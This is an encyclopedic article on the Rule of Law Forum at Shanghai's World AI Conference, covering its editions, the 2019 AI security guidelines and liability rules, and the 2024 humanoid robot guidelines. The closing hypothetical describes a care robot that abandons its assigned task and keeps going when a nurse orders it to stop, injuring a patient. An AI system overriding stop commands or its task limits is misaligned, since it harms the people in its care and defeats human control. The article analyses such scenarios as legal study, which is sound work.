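# The Rule of Law Forum of the World AI Conference in Shanghai

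## The forum, its organisers, editions and speakers

The Rule of Law Forum (世界人工智能大会法治论坛) is a meeting on AI and law held at the World AI Conference (WAIC), which Shanghai has hosted every year since 2018. At the forum, judges, prosecutors, law professors and company lawyers discuss who should be held responsible for harm that AI systems cause and how the state should regulate those systems. The Shanghai Law Society (上海市法学会), the city's official association of legal scholars and practitioners, is a leading organiser. The forum's main documents are guidelines on AI security from 2019, guidelines on humanoid robots from 2024, and a series of surveys called the Blue Book on AI and Rule of Law in the World.

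Liability is the legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying compensation. Soft law means written rules that parties follow by choice and that no court enforces as such. A law society cannot legislate, so its guidelines are soft law at most, unless a legislature or court later adopts them.

### WAIC and the bodies behind the forum

WAIC combines an exhibition with many talks. Eight bodies host it jointly, according to a briefing on the 2023 conference, *关于2023世界人工智能大会情况介绍*: the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency), the ministries for industry and for science, the Cyberspace Administration, the national academies of science and of engineering, the China Association for Science and Technology, and the Shanghai government. The 2021 conference had 108 forums, according to its own summary (世界人工智能大会, 2021). Apart from the opening and closing ceremonies,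 there were two plenary sessions, eleven theme forums and close to a hundred others. More than 140 forums were planned for 2026, according to *3000余项展品将亮相2026世界人工智能大会*, a report in the newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报).

A sub-forum is a WAIC session with its own organiser and programme, so readers can infer very little about who wrote a document from its launch "at WAIC". Several well-known WAIC texts on AI and law come from sessions that other institutions ran.

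The Shanghai Law Society can convene people and publish texts, and it is close to the state. Its president, Jiang Ping (姜平), is also its Communist Party secretary. He still held both posts in September 2026, according to *2026东方法治论坛在上海举行* (王, 2026), a report on another of the society's events, the Oriental Rule of Law Forum (东方法治论坛). Jia Yu, president of the Shanghai High People's Court, also attended. The two forums have similar names and share an organiser, but the Oriental forum is not part of WAIC. Its 2026 theme was international legal services, including help for Chinese companies expanding abroad.

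The Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate also appear on the forum's programme. The Court is China's highest court. It decides cases and issues judicial interpretations, which lower courts must apply. The Procuratorate is the highest prosecuting authority and directs the prosecutors' offices below it. An opening address by a senior official of either body does not have the legal force of a judicial interpretation.

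### Editions from 2018 to 2026

Reports confirm that the forum was held under its present name in 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2024. Records are missing for four other years, so it is unclear whether the forum met then.

| Year | Date | Theme | Organisers | Speakers on record | Documents and launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 19 September | AI and rule of law (a "high-level seminar") | Shanghai Law Society, nine co-sponsors | Gong Daoan | Shanghai initiative on AI and the future rule of law |
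| 2019 | 30 August to 1 September | No record | Shanghai Law Society; Shanghai University of Political Science and Law for the Youth Forum | No record | 2019 Guidelines; Blue Book |
| 2020 | 10 July | No record | No full list | Lin Zhongqin, Ji Weidong, Zheng Ge and colleagues | A university research centre; probably also an assessment of AI law in China |
| 2021 | Record missing | | | | |
| 2022 | Early September; Youth Forum on 2 September | Youth Forum: the metaverse | No record | A stand-in for Kong Xiangjun; Zheng Ge (Youth Forum) | No record |
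| 2023 | Record missing | | | | |
| 2024 | 6 July | Rule of law and ethics of humanoid robots | Shanghai Law Society presiding | Full programme below | Humanoid Robot Guidelines; Blue Book; a data compliance platform |
| 2025 | Record missing | | | | |
| 2026 | Record missing | | | | |

Law has been on WAIC's agenda since the first conference in 2018. Xi Jinping sent that conference a letter listing the fields in which AI raises new problems, with law ahead of security, employment, ethics and government. The news agency Xinhua recalled the letter in its account of the 2026 opening, *习近平主席出席2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式并发表主旨讲话侧记* (2026).

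The legal event that year was a "high-level seminar" at the Shanghai Science Hall, led by the Shanghai Law Society. *The High-Level Seminar on AI and Rule of Law* (Cui, 2020) lists nine co-sponsors, including the city's economic and information commission, the journal Oriental Law (东方法学) and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. A short item in the Shanghai daily Wenhui Bao, printed on the same page as 樊 (2018), *深度融合整体转型 主力军要上主战场*, reported more than 250 attendees. Gong Daoan, then a vice-mayor of Shanghai, gave a speech. The experts argued that AI needs law to guide it and can help improve the legal system. They wanted China to draw up AI laws, ethical norms and policies quickly, and to build up its capacity to assess and control AI's safety.

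The 2018 seminar can fairly be counted as the first edition, since it had the same lead organiser, subject and host conference as in later years. But it was not called the Rule of Law Forum, a name that first appears in reports from 2019.

The seminar also issued 人工智能与未来法治构建上海倡议, roughly "Shanghai initiative on AI and building the future rule of law". Wenhui Bao gave the title but none of the terms, so it is unclear what the initiative called for, and from whom. It is easily confused with the Shanghai Initiative for Safe and Secure AI Development, which came out of a session on security one day earlier. According to He (2018), in *Security paramount in AI field*, the security initiative called for risk assessment and oversight of critical processes such as machines' self-improvement and self-replication, for the protection of privacy, and for efforts to keep military abuse of AI from threatening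 peace. It also proposed a mechanism, based on laws and ethical norms, for establishing and sharing out responsibility in each setting where people use AI, but it did not settle who pays in any given setting.

Wenhui Bao's longer report on the security session explains why it is hard to decide who is liable when a machine that acts on its own injures somebody. At first sight the owner should be liable, but the machine is controlled by an algorithm the owner did not write, so perhaps the developer should be liable instead. The newspaper gave three reasons why examining the algorithm may not help much: the company can refuse to disclose it as a trade secret, most people could not follow the code, and a system can be so complex that even its programmers cannot explain a particular decision. The newspaper left the choice between owner and developer open. Although the report covers the neighbouring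 session, it is the clearest account in the 2018 coverage of the liability problem that the Rule of Law Forum exists to discuss.

The forum's name was settled by 2019, but there is little information about who spoke that year. The Shanghai Law Society launched a Blue Book at the Rule of Law Forum on the weekend of 31 August, according to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Blue book on global AI rule of law released* (2019). The 2019 Guidelines are dated 30 August. That same day, the society and Shanghai University of Political Science and Law sponsored a companion event for younger scholars, the Youth Forum on Rule of Law. The guests included a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law (NWUPL), according to NWUPL's *Vice-President Qi Si and others were invited to attend the Youth Forum* (2019).

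In **2020**, WAIC moved its exhibition online, and organisations released 27 reports and initiatives during the conference, including a Blue Book on AI law, according to the magazine 新民周刊 (2020). At the forum on 10 July, Shanghai Jiao Tong University unveiled a Center for Artificial Intelligence Governance and Law. The university summarised the arguments the centre's members made there (Shanghai Jiao Tong University, 2020).

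Zheng Ge, a law professor, divided the field in two. The "law of algorithms" is law that regulates software, for example by requiring transparency, explanations and data protection. The "algorithm of law" is software that expresses legal rules and so changes how legal institutions work. The two overlap, because a court that relies on software needs transparency rules for its own tools. Cheng Jinhua, deputy dean of the law school, predicted a revolution in legal research. Cheng said that a century ago legal doctrine taught scholars to look at the legal system from within, and that they now also need to look at it from outside and use scientific methods to close the gap between legal norms and facts. Lin Zhongqin, the university's president, hoped the centre would help to form a system that includes policies, ethics, laws and regulations, which in effect means using soft law alongside legislation.

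The same day, Liao Guoxun, who headed the Shanghai Party committee's commission for political and legal affairs, compared the rule of law to laying tracks so that the train of AI can run safely, Zhou (2020) reported in *Shanghai has sound progress in rule of law for AI*. In this comparison, law is a condition for growth and comes before it. But an assessment the Shanghai Law Society published that day found that legal research lagged behind practice and needed to speed up. Liu Xiaohong, a member of the assessment's editorial committee and president of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, added that academic research on AI law was most developed in Shanghai, Beijing, Chongqing, Tianjin, Guangdong and Henan. Zhou did not name the session, but given the publisher and the date it was probably the Rule of Law Forum.

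Two events are again on record for 2022. Kong Xiangjun, a law professor, was scheduled to speak at the main forum, but epidemic controls kept Kong away and Liu Wei, an associate professor, attended instead. Kong's subject was a new article on commercial data for China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, as a way to carry out the central government's plans for property rights in data. This matters for AI because developers need other people's data. Unfair-competition law would forbid certain ways of taking or using data, which is a narrower step than making data property. The account comes from Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *SJTU Scholars Delivered Keynote Speeches at the 2022 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2022).

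The Youth Forum discussed the metaverse, meaning shared virtual worlds, under a title that translates roughly as "a digital world where human rules apply". 上观新闻's *重磅阵容丨2022世界人工智能大会法治青年论坛演讲嘉宾* (2022) announced 13 young scholars from China and abroad for the afternoon of 2 September. At least one of them, Yan Yichao, was a computer-vision researcher, not a lawyer. Zheng Ge spoke at this forum too, and argued that the answers to the metaverse's main problems depend mostly on the policy and legal choices people make now.

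There is no record of the Rule of Law Forum meeting in 2021, 2023, 2025 or 2026. WAIC itself took place in those years and law remained on its agenda, but this does not show that the forum met. The Shanghai Municipal Government (2023) included "rule of law and security" among ten topics for that year's conference. In 2026, 新华社 reported that Xi Jinping called in the opening speech for laws and regulations on AI, together with technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

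Institutions outside the Rule of Law Forum launched the best-known legal documents that came out of WAIC in those years. In 2023 Tongji University and the technology company Baidu released a white paper on legal responsibility for self-driving cars that need no human help, either within set limits (level L4) or everywhere (L5). It came from Tongji's Intelligent Society Forum, according to Shine's *Ethical guidelines, risk assessment on AI released at WAIC* (2023). In 2025 the Global AI Governance Rules Map came from a forum that China University of Political Science and Law ran with UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, according to *Conference emphasizes need to bolster cross-border AI governance* (He, 2025). The map could understandably be mistaken for the Rule of Law Forum's work, because Zhang Linghan, the professor who led the work on it, had been on that forum's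 programme a year earlier.

### The 2024 programme

The 2024 edition has by far the fullest record, although most of it dates from before the event. The news site Shanghai Observer (上观新闻) published the schedule, *议程|2024世界人工智能大会法治论坛* (2024), on 5 July. Shanghai University of Political Science and Law's *Intl students bridge law, AI in Shanghai* shows that the forum met the next day and gives its theme.

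Jiang Ping was to preside over the opening. Three officials were to give addresses: Mao Zhonghua, a vice-president of the Supreme People's Court; Miao Shengming, a full-time member of the procuratorial committee of the Supreme People's Procuratorate, with deputy-ministerial rank; and Gan Zangchun, a vice-president of the China Law Society. The moderators, Zhang Xin and Wang Huawei, had both written for a special issue of Oriental Law on humanoid robots.

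Six talks shared the following hour, which left about ten minutes for each:

- Shi Jianzhong, vice-president of China University of Political Science and Law, on setting up "institutional special zones" for AI.
- Jiang Lei, chief scientist of a national and local innovation centre for humanoid robots, on open-source development (publishing designs and code for others to reuse) as a help to the robot industry.
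- Qin Hourong, a mathematician at Nanjing University, on mathematics and the evolution of civilisation.
- Shao Yilei, dean of an AI finance institute at East China Normal University, on the legal and ethical questions that arise as humanoid robots move from science fiction to reality.
- Peter Ganea, a researcher at Tongji University, on intellectual property in inventions and creative works that AI generates, and what the debate could mean for robotics.
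- Zhang Linghan, also a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, on the ethical challenges of humanoid robots.

The available sources contain little of what the speakers argued. Shanghai University of Political Science and Law confirms that open-source innovation and intellectual property came up, but its account is mainly about the foreign students who attended. The Shanghai Law Society planned to stream the morning on its WeChat, Douyin and Toutiao channels, so recordings may exist.

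Shi's title, the most suggestive of the six, borrows from China's special economic zones, where the government tried out market rules in a few places before extending them. Testing AI rules the same way would limit the damage from a bad rule and let legislators see how a rule works before they write it into national law. But if a company trains a system under relaxed rules in one district and sells it everywhere, people outside the district carry part of the risk. There is no record of whether Shi addressed this problem.

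Liability appears in none of the six titles, which is a little surprising for a legal forum about robots that will walk among people. It may well have come up under "legal and ethical reflections" or in the industry panel that followed. The panelists were Hu Huangang, who runs legal compliance and intellectual property at the online retailer JD; Li Jia, vice-president for legal affairs at Tencent; Wu Mengyi, a vice-president of Baidu; Adam Ruttenberg, a partner at the American law firm Cooley; and Zhong Junhao of the Shanghai AI Industry Association. Nobody on the list represented consumers, workers or insurers, who presumably have their own views on who should pay when a robot hurts someone.

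The morning ended with three launches, and the timetable allowed six minutes for each. Shi Weidong, the society's full-time vice-president and a deputy director of the city's expert committee on AI ethics and governance, was to present the Humanoid Robot Guidelines, and Cui Yadong (崔亚东) was to present the 2024 Blue Book. Representatives of the society, the Shanghai Data Exchange and the database company Tongfang Knowledge Network were to introduce a cloud platform for checking that data transfers comply with the law. Six minutes is hardly enough to debate a set of guidelines, so any real argument about the text must have happened elsewhere.

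### Cui Yadong and the courts

Cui's career shows how close the forum is to the judiciary. In 2017 Cui was president of the Shanghai High People's Court, the city's top court, one level below the Supreme People's Court. Cui later wrote the account of the 2018 seminar and became chief editor of the Blue Book.

While still in office, Cui (2017) made a case for AI in the courts in *“Artificial Intelligence” Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative*. The paper starts from a dispute between legal formalists and legal realists. Formalists treat law as a closed logical system in which a judge deduces the verdict from the legal rule and the facts. If they are right, a machine that follows the logic can reach a fair result, an idea critics have mocked as justice from a vending machine. Realists hold that experience and social interests shape judgments more than logic does, which suggests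 that software should look for patterns in past judgments. Cui found the first view too mechanical and the second too loose, and took a middle position, the theory of "open texture", in which logic still applies but has limits. In practice, software can handle easy questions by rule. For hard ones, it forms a preliminary answer from the rules, the parties' statements and common sense, then checks that answer against earlier cases.

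Cui expected the system to have two main benefits. Judges would treat similar cases more alike because it would show them related judgments and the relevant law. The system would also leave less room for favouritism, since a machine has no material desires or personal attachments. This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because although a machine cannot take a bribe, one that learns from old judgments can consistently repeat their flaws.

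The court had already built such a system for criminal cases. Senior Party officials gave it the task, which became known as the 206 Project, in February 2017, and the court worked with the police, the prosecutors and iFlytek. A trial run began on 3 May. The software reads the case file, compares the evidence with a fixed standard for the offence, and warns officials about defects, contradictions and irregular procedure. By the end of June the team had chosen 18 offences to write evidence standards for, and the database held 16.95 million items, nearly all of them court documents. The system was meant to prevent wrongful convictions, but these figures do not measure whether it did.

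The editor of the forum's survey of AI law had earlier overseen the introduction of AI in a large court system. That experience brings practical knowledge that few law professors have. It also means that the editor, one of the forum's leading figures, had a stake in judicial AI well before the forum began to discuss how to regulate it. iFlytek, the court's partner on the software, co-sponsored the 2018 seminar.

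## The 2019 guidelines on AI security and law

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference's *WAIC Artificial Intelligence Security and Rule of Law Guidelines* is the earliest known document to carry the forum's name. This short text lists dangers from AI and proposes legal responses. It came out in Chinese on 30 August 2019. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre that translates Chinese policy documents, published an English version in January 2020.

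The guidelines have no effective date, penalties or enforcing body. They first appeared as an image in an article on Guangming Wang, a news portal linked to a Communist Party newspaper for intellectuals. They record what some people at WAIC proposed in 2019, not current Chinese policy.

### Who wrote the guidelines

CSET's translators found no named authors, so they listed WAIC as the author. The text is signed, though, by the World Artificial Intelligence Security Summit and the Rule of Law Forum, which makes the guidelines a joint product of a session on security and the session on law. The translators also placed the release just before the conference opened. But the text is dated 30 August, the second day of the conference, which ran from 29 to 31 August according to Xinhua's *Shanghai hosts 2019 World Artificial Intelligence Conference to boost innovation* (2019).

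The signature ties the guidelines to the forum but does not identify who drafted them. The text does not mention the Shanghai Law Society. A notice from the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality credited the society with the Blue Book launched at the same forum and did not mention the guidelines. This omission is weak evidence against the society's involvement, since the notice is only a few sentences long.

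Some circumstantial evidence points the other way. On 2 July 2019 Shanghai set up an expert committee on security in the AI industry, and Shi Weidong of the Shanghai Law Society attended the founding meeting, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019). The experts discussed legal support for AI security and issued an initiative with eight aims, four of which (clear responsibilities, privacy, fair algorithms and transparent supervision) are also themes of the guidelines. However, as He reported, the 2018 security initiative had already included the first three, so the overlap may show only that Shanghai's AI policy circles kept returning to the same list. Both initiatives also included the peaceful use of AI, which is missing from the guidelines.

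The society's role in drafting or releasing the guidelines therefore remains unproven, since no known source connects it to the text itself.

### Dangers and remedies

The guidelines have five parts, on algorithms, data, intellectual property, employment and liability. Each part opens with "risks and challenges" and continues with a "rule of law response". According to the preamble, governance should concentrate on a few key issues each year, and these five were the issues for 2019. No second instalment appears in records of the later forums.

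Most of the responses are instructions without a subject, such as "carry out" or "strengthen", so it is often unclear who would have to act. Only one of the fourteen, on supervising algorithms, explicitly assigns a task to governments. In the table, "probably" marks an actor inferred from the kind of remedy.

| Danger | Proposed remedy | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws, including openings for hackers | A quality assessment system, tests of key applications, support for security research | Probably regulators and testing bodies |
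| Biased design | Laws that bring ethical norms into the design of algorithms | Legislators, then developers |
| Black-box algorithms | A legal requirement to design explainable systems; supervision at several levels | Legislators, governments, AI companies and their industry |
| Loss of privacy | Data legislation, strict enforcement, closer checks on the use of sensitive data | AI companies; probably legislators and regulators |
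| Theft of data and attacks on it | The same legislation, with rules and standards graded by level | Probably legislators and regulators |
| Poor or insufficient data | Data sharing, training databases for each industry, AI methods that need less data | Probably public bodies and companies |
| Rivals copying what an algorithm does | Wider patent protection and faster examination | Probably legislators and the patent office |
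| Unclear rights in data | Rules on ownership, followed by more sharing | Companies; probably legislators |
| Unclear rights in works made with AI | Copyright for works that qualify | Probably courts and copyright authorities |
| Structural unemployment | Assessment of risks to jobs; regulation of affected industries and help for them | Probably legislators and labour authorities |
| Shortage of workers with new skills | AI teaching in schools, vocational training, help with changing careers | Probably education authorities |
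| Wider income gaps | Redistribution of income | Probably central and local government |

**Algorithms.** The testing proposal has no pass mark and no consequence for a system that fails. It also doesn't define a "key" application, so a company could not tell whether its product needed a test. The guidelines call for laws requiring explainable design, but they also acknowledge that developers find it increasingly hard to explain fully how their own algorithms reach decisions. If so, a strict law would rule out many useful systems. A looser one would have to define how much explanation is enough, and the guidelines contain no such standard.

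**Data.** The guidelines describe three stages of the threat to privacy. A system may collect sensitive information automatically. It may then infer sensitive facts from harmless ones, such as an illness from a list of purchases. Finally, somebody may pass the data to another company or country without permission. The guidelines leave the remedies to legislators and companies and give no rights to the people whose data is at stake. Ten weeks earlier, the government's expert committee on AI governance, 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会 (2019), had gone further in its eight national principles. It wanted people to be able to know and choose how others use their data, and to withdraw permission.

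The guidelines cover hacking in less detail, although they mention it in three of their five parts. They include no duty to report a breach and no minimum standard of security, only the general call for legislation, with rules that vary by level and type of application. Shanghai later adopted a graded scheme for AI products. Its 2022 regulation manages high-risk products by list, according to 看看新闻's *贡献“上海方案” 以AI之力促全球普惠向善* (2026). The guidelines also proposed supporting AI that learns from smaller data sets, but the leading developers went on to train on far more data.

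The part on intellectual property deals mainly with the commercial worries of AI companies. Copyright in software protects the code as written, so a rival can write different code that does the same job. Patents protect more, but they are hard and slow to get. The guidelines therefore call for patent law to cover more algorithms. They do not mention that this could also have helped with the black-box problem, because a patent applicant has to publish how the invention works, while a trade secret stays hidden.

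Copyright protects a database if its maker showed originality in selecting or arranging the contents, which is hard to establish when software collects the data. For works made with AI, the guidelines proposed examining how the work was created to decide who owns it. They did not assign ownership to the developer, the user or anyone else.

**Employment.** The drafters expected AI to replace some skilled professionals as well as workers in routine jobs. They accepted this but wanted it to be "orderly", with special protection for workers on low and middle incomes. They wanted companies to earn large profits from AI and the state to correct the resulting inequality through "secondary distribution", which means taxes and social spending. But they didn't propose any specific taxes or benefits, or any duties for employers who replace staff with software.

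### Who answers for harm

Part V covers crimes and "infringement" involving AI products or services. "Infringement" is most likely a translation of 侵权, the usual Chinese term for a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. The remedies in Part V all concern torts, and it contains no proposals about whom to prosecute for crimes.

The guidelines start from the position that an AI product is a tool and cannot bear legal duties, which fall instead on its designers, producers, operators and users. This position applies only to the present "age of weak artificial intelligence", in which systems do particular tasks without general understanding or consciousness. The guidelines list future systems with "self-awareness" among the possible causes of harm but set no special rule for them, leaving their legal status to later law.

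Liability then depends on fault, meaning that somebody did something wrong or failed to take proper care. The guidelines distinguish three cases:

- If designers, producers, operators or users were at fault, they share the liability according to how much each was to blame.
- If an outside intruder caused the harm, the intruder is accountable.
- If the harm came from a hazard that nobody could have predicted early in the product's development, because of the limits of technology, insurance or a similar mechanism should spread the cost.

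This was much more specific than the national principles of that June. In those principles, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会) called for a system of accountability and clear responsibilities for developers, users and the people affected, but did not say whether a victim would have to show fault.

Even so, the three rules leave much to later law. They do not specify who has to prove fault, which in an ordinary civil claim is the victim. The rule on intruders is also incomplete. Suppose a company ignores a known security hole and a hacker uses it to cause an accident. The general principle of fault suggests that the company should pay part of the damages, but the rule on intruders, read alone, would make only the hacker liable, and the victim may never find the hacker. The guidelines also leave open who would buy insurance, whether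 it would be compulsory and how much it would cover.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a retailer buys a program that ranks job applications. The developer trained it on the retailer's past hiring decisions, in which managers mostly chose men. The program gives a well-qualified woman a low score, and the retailer rejects her.

The guidelines cover her problem in general terms, because Part I lists algorithmic bias as a danger. But they attribute bias to the values of the people who design algorithms. Here the bias came from the data, and the designers may have had no prejudice. The section on data quality mentions sets that are too small, too uniform or contaminated, and a record with few successful women is arguably too uniform. It could also be a complete and accurate record of unfair decisions, a problem the guidelines do not seem to address.

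The remedies in Part I would only indirectly help a job applicant whom software scored badly. A law requiring explainable systems might eventually let her find out why she got that score. The guidelines give her no right to know that software ranked her or to have a person review her application. The national principles would at least have people informed about the use of AI and its possible effects. Part IV, on employment, protects workers whom AI replaces but doesn't cover how employers choose between applicants.

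She cannot claim compensation from the program. The guidelines do not define "designer", "producer", "operator" or "user", but the developer is a designer and probably also a producer, and the retailer is an operator, a user, or both. She would first need to show that the rejection was a legal wrong, which depends on employment discrimination law, and the guidelines do not mention that law.

The next step is to establish fault. The developer was at fault if its own tests showed that women scored lower and it sold the program anyway, and so was the retailer if it saw that its shortlists were nearly all male and kept using the program. If a court put her loss at 100,000 yuan and divided the blame 70 to 30, the developer would owe 70,000 yuan and the retailer 30,000. But if the developer has gone bankrupt, the guidelines do not specify whether she can collect the full sum from the retailer or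 has to bear most of the loss herself.

She may not get that far, because she has seen only a rejection. The companies she is suing hold the test results and the shortlists, and the developer may be unable to explain the score even if it wants to.

The hardest case is when both companies took reasonable care but the bias remained. Nobody is at fault, so nobody is liable. The insurance proposal does not help, because it covers only hazards that nobody could predict, and the drafters had listed algorithmic bias as a known risk. No rule in the guidelines fits this case, so the applicant bears the loss. This is probably the most serious gap in the scheme, because AI commonly involves known risks that careful people cannot fully remove.

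### Alternatives to the fault rule

Chinese legal scholars have proposed several ways to close that gap. In *The Challenge of AI Damage to Traditional Tort Law and Legislative Response*, Ning Jincheng and Li Ruisheng (2020) agreed with the guidelines that AI has no legal personality, but argued that AI is a product, so product liability should apply and designers should pay for harm from a defect even without fault. The designer would also have to prove that the design was sound, because victims can hardly prove that it was not. Ning and Li wanted ethical norms to count in deciding what a defect is, so a program that discriminates might be defective even when it runs as intended. Shifting the burden of proof would help the applicant, who lacks evidence, but product liability might still not cover her lost job, since it usually deals with injuries and damaged property.

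In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Wu defends the guidelines' position, arguing that a "high-risk" label cannot by itself justify making someone pay without fault, and that a fault rule lets courts look closely at what each party did. That is a fair point when the court can find out what each party did, but in the hiring case it often could not.

A compromise is to presume fault unless the defendant can show that it took proper care. *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* (2024), a proposal for a future Chinese AI law, would apply liability without fault to high-risk AI, presumed fault to limited-risk AI and ordinary fault to low-risk AI. Presumed fault would suit the rejected applicant fairly well, because the companies would have to produce their records, although a company that had been careful would still owe her nothing. Xu Rongling (2025), in *Conflicts and corrections in the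 attribution logic of tort liability legislation for artificial intelligence*, objects to tying liability to risk levels. Xu argues that this confuses administrative law, which should manage technological risk in the public interest, with tort law, where the rule should depend on which of the victim's rights was violated.

The question was still open in September 2026. 陈 (2026) reported in *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* that Li Shuguang, dean of Tianjin University's law school, listed the allocation of responsibility among the new challenges for the law at a meeting in Tianjin that month and called for faster work on a basic AI law. The 2019 drafters had based their liability rules on the premise that AI is a tool, but Li said it is no longer just a tool for processing information and is increasingly a system that acts in the real world.

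## The 2024 guidelines on humanoid robots

The Shanghai Law Society's *人形机器人治理导则* (2024), the Humanoid Robot Guidelines, consists of 30 short articles in Chinese followed by an English version. The society led the drafting, according to China Electronics News's *上海出台《人形机器人治理导则》* (2024), and the forum published the text on 6 July 2024. The guidelines are soft law. They contain a fair number of duties but rarely specify who must perform them, and they set no penalty for failing to do so.

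### Aims, support for industry and duties

The six chapters cover goals, basic principles, innovation, risk management, global governance and supplementary provisions. Duties appear in three chapters, so the articles are easier to sort by content than by chapter.

| Kind | Articles | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | 1–5, 8, 23, 24, 28 | Robots that serve people, inclusive development, shared global rules |
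| Support for industry | 10–16 | Investment, research, standards, patents, training |
| Duties | 6, 7, 9, 17–22, 25–27 | Safety, control, data protection, inspection, education |
| Status of the text | 29, 30 | Publication, revision, signature |

The aims are very general. Article 4 promotes "human-robot symbiosis", and Article 5 links robots to a "community with a shared future for mankind", a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy. Article 24 is more practical. It encourages interested parties to make rules for a limited area first, an idea close to the "institutional special zones" in the title of Shi Jianzhong's talk the same morning.

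The chapter on innovation is the longest of the six. It calls on governments, companies and universities in all countries to invest more in humanoid robots. It also asks for open supply chains, unified technical standards, stronger intellectual property rights and a global partnership programme with demonstration users. This is a lot of industrial policy for a document about governance, though less surprising given that one signatory is an industry association and another builds robots.

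### What the duties require

Only three of the twelve duties specify who should act. Article 17 applies to developers, manufacturers, sellers and users, Article 18 to users, and Article 22 to developers. Readers have to infer who should carry out the other nine.

Article 17 adds very little on responsibility, although it looks like the central provision on the subject. Each of the four groups bears the "corresponding" obligations under the law, so a seller's obligations, for example, have to be found in other laws. The article also encourages, but does not require, bodies that study robot ethics and review compliance.

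Under Article 6, the design and manufacture of a robot must follow human values and must not endanger human life, dignity or freedom. The article sets no level of acceptable risk. Any heavy machine that can fall over poses some danger to people, so a manufacturer would need limits on weight, speed or force to know whether it complied. The English version is also broader than the Chinese, because it includes the phrase "ensuring the preservation" of life, dignity and freedom. That wording could cover a robot that fails to help a choking man, even if the robot did nothing to endanger him.

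Article 7 calls for continuously improving the transparency of the robot's AI models, so that people can understand its decisions and control what it does. A company could meet this duty with a robot that remained mostly opaque, as long as each version was somewhat more transparent than the last. This duty is weaker than the law on explainable design that the 2019 Guidelines called for.

Article 19 requires robots to carry out tasks by preset rules and procedures, with no unauthorised change to the goal or the method. The ban on changing the goal is sensible, but the ban on changing the method is harder to apply, because a useful robot has to walk around a chair that somebody has moved. Presumably whoever sets up the robot can authorise a range of methods, but the article does not specify who may give permission or how broad it can be. The article also fits badly with robots that keep learning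 after they are sold. Yang Qingfeng, a scholar of the ethics of technology, told 新民周刊 in 2025 that robots need a few rigid basic values but also some room for unsupervised learning, with no limit on their capacity to evolve.

Article 20 calls for stronger data privacy protection in the design, manufacture and use of humanoid robots, and for compliance with existing laws and technical standards. The article does not limit what a robot may record, even in a private home, where its cameras could be on all day.

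Three further duties concern supervision over a longer period:

- Article 25 provides for safety assessment and certification before sale, regular maintenance and inspection during use, and recycling at the end. It names no certifying body and no interval between inspections.
- Article 26 promises a regular *Global Humanoid Robot Safety Assessment Report*, with channels for the public to respond and take part in oversight. It does not name a publisher.
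- Article 27 provides for public education, partly so that users do not become unsuitably dependent on a robot emotionally. It leaves the design of the robot alone, although a company can make a robot more or less likely to cause attachment.

The remaining duties are about misuse. Users should get training and must not use robots for illegal or unethical purposes (18), and there should be warning and emergency systems (9 and 21).

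### The two versions of Article 22

The most concrete duty in the text is in Article 22, under which developers should set up a risk warning procedure and a "background" interruption procedure (后台中断程序). "Background" refers to the system behind the product, most likely the developer's servers, so in practice this is a way to stop the robot remotely.

The Chinese and English versions differ on when the developer should interrupt the robot. In the Chinese version, there must be an actual or possible breach of law or ethics, and the user must be unable to control it. The English version covers situations where "users cannot maintain control or when the robots may potentially violate laws", so either condition is enough.

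| Situation | Chinese version | English version |
|---|---|---|
| The user cannot stop the robot, and it is about to injure somebody | Interrupt | Interrupt |
| The user cannot stop the robot, but it is circling harmlessly in an empty hall | No duty | Interrupt |
| The user has full control and is illegally filming a neighbour with the robot | No duty | Interrupt |
| The user has full control and is doing nothing wrong | No duty | No duty |

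The difference in the second row matters less than it seems. The Chinese wording includes possible breaches, and a robot that nobody can control may soon do damage, so a cautious developer would stop it anyway. The difference in the third row is substantive, because the English version requires a developer to be able to override an owner who is in full control. To know when to do so, the developer would need to monitor what owners do with their robots, which is in tension with the privacy duty in Article 20.

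The guidelines do not specify which language version prevails. The Chinese version is probably the original, since all the first signatories are Chinese, but a foreign company would most likely decide whether to sign after reading the English one. The two versions also differ in smaller ways. Article 21 concerns "illegal" use in Chinese and "unauthorized" use in English, and a use can easily be one without the other.

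Neither version deals with timing. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) describes a Unitree H1 robot that thrashed while hanging from a crane in a laboratory, brought the crane down and narrowly missed the technicians. A remote stop that depends on someone at the developer's office noticing the problem would probably come too late in a case like this. A robot also needs a stop that works on the spot, and Article 22 does not mention one.

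### A care robot that departs from its task

Suppose a nursing home buys a humanoid robot to bring patients their meals. One evening the robot puts down the tray and starts lifting a patient out of bed without being told to. The nurse orders it to stop and presses the stop control on a tablet, but the robot doesn't stop. It drops the patient, who breaks a hip.

During a public demonstration in Chengdu, a humanoid robot malfunctioned and hit an elderly spectator, injuring them, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026).

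The robot's conduct clearly conflicts with Article 19 because it switched tasks without permission. Since a robot cannot bear a duty, a person or company must be responsible for the breach. The developer is the obvious candidate if its software allowed the switch, but the nursing home would be a better candidate if it had changed the settings to let the robot choose its own tasks.

The developer also breached Article 22 if it had provided no working remote stop. Both language versions apply, since the nurse had lost control and the robot was about to hurt somebody. Article 22 requires an interruption but does not define a safe one. If the developer used a working stop while the robot was holding the patient, and the robot's arms went limp, the stop itself would cause the fall.

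The developer and manufacturer probably breached Article 6 as well, because their product endangered a human life. A breach is less certain if they had tested the robot carefully and nobody could have foreseen the fault, since the article does not specify whether careful companies are excused. The nursing home breached Article 18 if it let an untrained nurse work with the robot, and it went against Article 25 if it skipped the maintenance. Under Article 17, the seller's position depends entirely on other law.

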